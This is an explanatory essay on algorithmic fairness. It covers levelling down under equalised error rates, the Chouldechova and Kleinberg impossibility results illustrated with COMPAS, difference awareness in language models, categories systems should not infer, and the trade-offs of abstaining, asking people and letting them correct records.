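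Equalizing error rates can make results worse for the better-off group even if nobody intends it. Fairness methods usually look for the most accurate model with equal error rates across groups. Changing the answers the model is unsure about reduces accuracy least, because those answers were little better than guesses. Both groups have such answers, so the method changes some in each, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell ran the introductory examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both cases the figures for the better-off group got worse. The toolkits' standard reports don't show this because they give only the gap between groups. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap by missing more cases in every group.

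Reputation is partly a matter of comparison, which slightly complicates the objection. If Intuit's software had misheard every employee as often as D.K. says it misheard her, her manager would have had no reason to rank her below her colleagues. But every employee would then have seemed to ignore the script, and her record would still have been false.

Levelling down can make sense as a protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could have them. It can also make sense when a benefit is scarce, but accuracy is not scarce, since a correct transcript for one speaker takes nothing from another.

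Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. A company might decide, for example, that its software must catch at least 70% of cancers in each group. Making the software worse for white patients would then not help it meet the target. In their demonstration on the census data, they raised the share of women whom the model labelled high earners to match the men's share, which they left unchanged. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did.

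The proposal answers the objection, but the minimum has to cover both missed cases and false alarms. Software could catch every cancer by labeling everyone high risk, but that would also give a false picture of the group.

### When the groups really differ

Another problem with the argument is that equal accuracy can be defined in several ways. When a property is more common in one group than in the other, a system that meets one definition may fail another.

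Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B hold an opinion, and a system portrays both shares correctly. The last column shows what happens if a developer then changes the answers for group B until both of group B's error rates match group A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with group A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the opinion | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| System says they hold it | 60 | 30 | 45 |
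| False positives | 12 | 6 | 21 |
| False negatives | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At first, a "yes" is equally likely to be correct for both groups, but people in group A who reject the opinion are more than three times as likely as their counterparts in group B to have it attributed to them. Equalising the error rates removes that difference but inflates group B's share from 30% to 45%.

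This is not a quirk of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that has the property and v is the share of "yes" answers that are right. If two groups differ in p but have the same v, they can't also match on both false positive rate and false negative rate.

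Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If, in both groups, 65% of high-risk labels were right and 35% of reoffenders were not labelled high-risk, the equation would give false positive rates of 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

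Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. First, about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% should have the property, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who lack it should also get the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups. It can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases.

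There are two good ways to pursue fairness despite the theorem. One is to choose the kind of equality that fits the harm. A pollster who publishes group shares should care most about the signed group error, while someone who uses the same answers to single out individuals should worry about false positives. The other is to make the system more accurate. If the system in the table were right about 98% of its "yes" answers and missed 2% of the people who hold the opinion, the false positive rates would be 3% and 0.9%. The conflict would still exist, but it would affect far fewer people. Such accuracy is realistic for a transcript, where the right answer is in the recording, but much less so for a forecast of what a defendant will do.

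The base rates may also be wrong. Risk tools generally learn from arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p is an error in the ground truth.

### Equal outputs and faithful outputs

Some developers go further and try to make the outputs themselves the same for every group. In the example above, a system that put both groups at 45% would get the total exactly right but hide a real difference of 30 points.

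*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which language models treat people alike when the facts differ. Claude stated that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and its image generator had earlier produced images of racially diverse Nazis. The paper reviews 37 tests of fairness in language models, and a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. It also reports that instructions to avoid bias can make models worse at recognising real differences.

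Whether a model should treat groups differently can be a question of fact or a question of value. US law generally lets a shop refuse to employ someone who insists on wearing a baseball cap, but requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike has the law wrong. Whether employers should try harder to recruit Black teachers is a question of value. Anyone who tests a model on it has to state which values the test assumes, and users may reject those values.

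Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models have learned about such differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models first decide whether the difference between the groups mattered, then answer the question. This gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But they used only the questions of value, so a better score means closer agreement with the test's values, not greater factual accuracy. The score also counts only questions where the expected answer is to treat the groups differently, so a model that always did so would score highly. The researchers report a second score to detect this.

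Whether an output is faithful depends on what it is compared with. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish between outputs that depart from the world as it is and outputs that depart from the world as it would be without unjust discrimination. A simulated survey should match the world as it is, because its readers want to know what people think. A request for a picture of "a doctor" doesn't refer to a particular doctor, so a developer can reasonably show a higher proportion of women than the current workforce has.

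### Categories that a system should not guess

The argument for equal accuracy holds only if the system should be classifying people by the category in question. Some categories cannot be determined from the available data, such as sexuality from a photograph of a face. For others, a correct answer could do more harm than a wrong one. Software that could reliably identify undocumented migrants from their language, birthplace and contacts would help a government detain them, and making it equally reliable for every nationality would put more of them at risk.

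The usual reply is that nobody can detect discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group, a concern Andrus and Villeneuve take seriously. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and local authorities left race out of their records, which obscured how badly the virus was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. This is a reason to collect information from people who agree to give it and to use it only for the evaluation, but it doesn't justify a product that guesses the category of everyone within range of a camera.

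### Remedies that undo each other

Deciding not to guess has a cost of its own. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* describes several remedies for one harm that cause another.

Removing tags such as "woman" or "Black" stops an image tagger from assigning people to the wrong group and from treating the boundaries between groups as fixed. But the tagger then leaves suffragists out of its description of a suffrage march, and it can no longer show that everyone in a picture of a boardroom is a man.

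The same conflict arises with tags for objects. A developer might delete the tags for religious clothing because the software sometimes applies them to the wrong garment and makes a tradition look ridiculous. The system can then no longer label that clothing, though it still labels suits.

Filtering does not solve the problem, because a developer who wants to keep pornography that demeans women out of a tagger needs other software to find it, and that software also makes mistakes. For example, when the social network Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

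These conflicts are worst when a developer looks for one rule to cover every use. Many ease if the system can leave the tag blank or the people in the picture can supply it themselves.

### Abstaining, asking and correcting

A system can abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, and that abstaining can even lower accuracy for the group where it is already lowest.

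Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap between groups if it makes confident errors about one of them. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, where it relies on a stereotype and often gives wrong answers with high confidence. It then abstains on 10 people in group A, including 5 it would have got right, and on 30 in group B, including 25 it would have got right. Among the remaining answers, accuracy rises to 94% for group A and falls to 50% for group B. Group B also has three times as many people left without an answer.

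Whether a blank does harm depends on what replaces it. If the software leaves a patient's call untranscribed and a nurse listens to it instead, the patient may be better off, provided the nurse has time and understands the accent. If nobody steps in, the patient is missing from the record. Abstaining works best when the answer was never needed, as with the gender of a stranger in a photograph. A system that never gives a gender also leaves no group with more blanks than another.

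Lee and colleagues' results strengthen the case for asking people about their identity instead of guessing it. Some people will decline to answer, which leaves blanks in the data. Asking also makes people think about their privacy, as Andrus and Villeneuve point out, and this is uncomfortable for a company but surely good for the people concerned. Asking is useless when the person stands to gain from a wrong answer or isn't there to ask, as with a suspect on a shop's camera.

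The remaining option is to let people correct what a system has got wrong about them. This suits facts they know better than anyone, such as what they said or how they voted, and each correction could give developers a new training example from a case where the model failed. But people can only correct output they see, and the subjects of captions and care summaries often don't see it. If only confident or well-informed people complain, only their records will improve. A council could avoid some of these problems by reading each summary back to the person before anyone acts on it.
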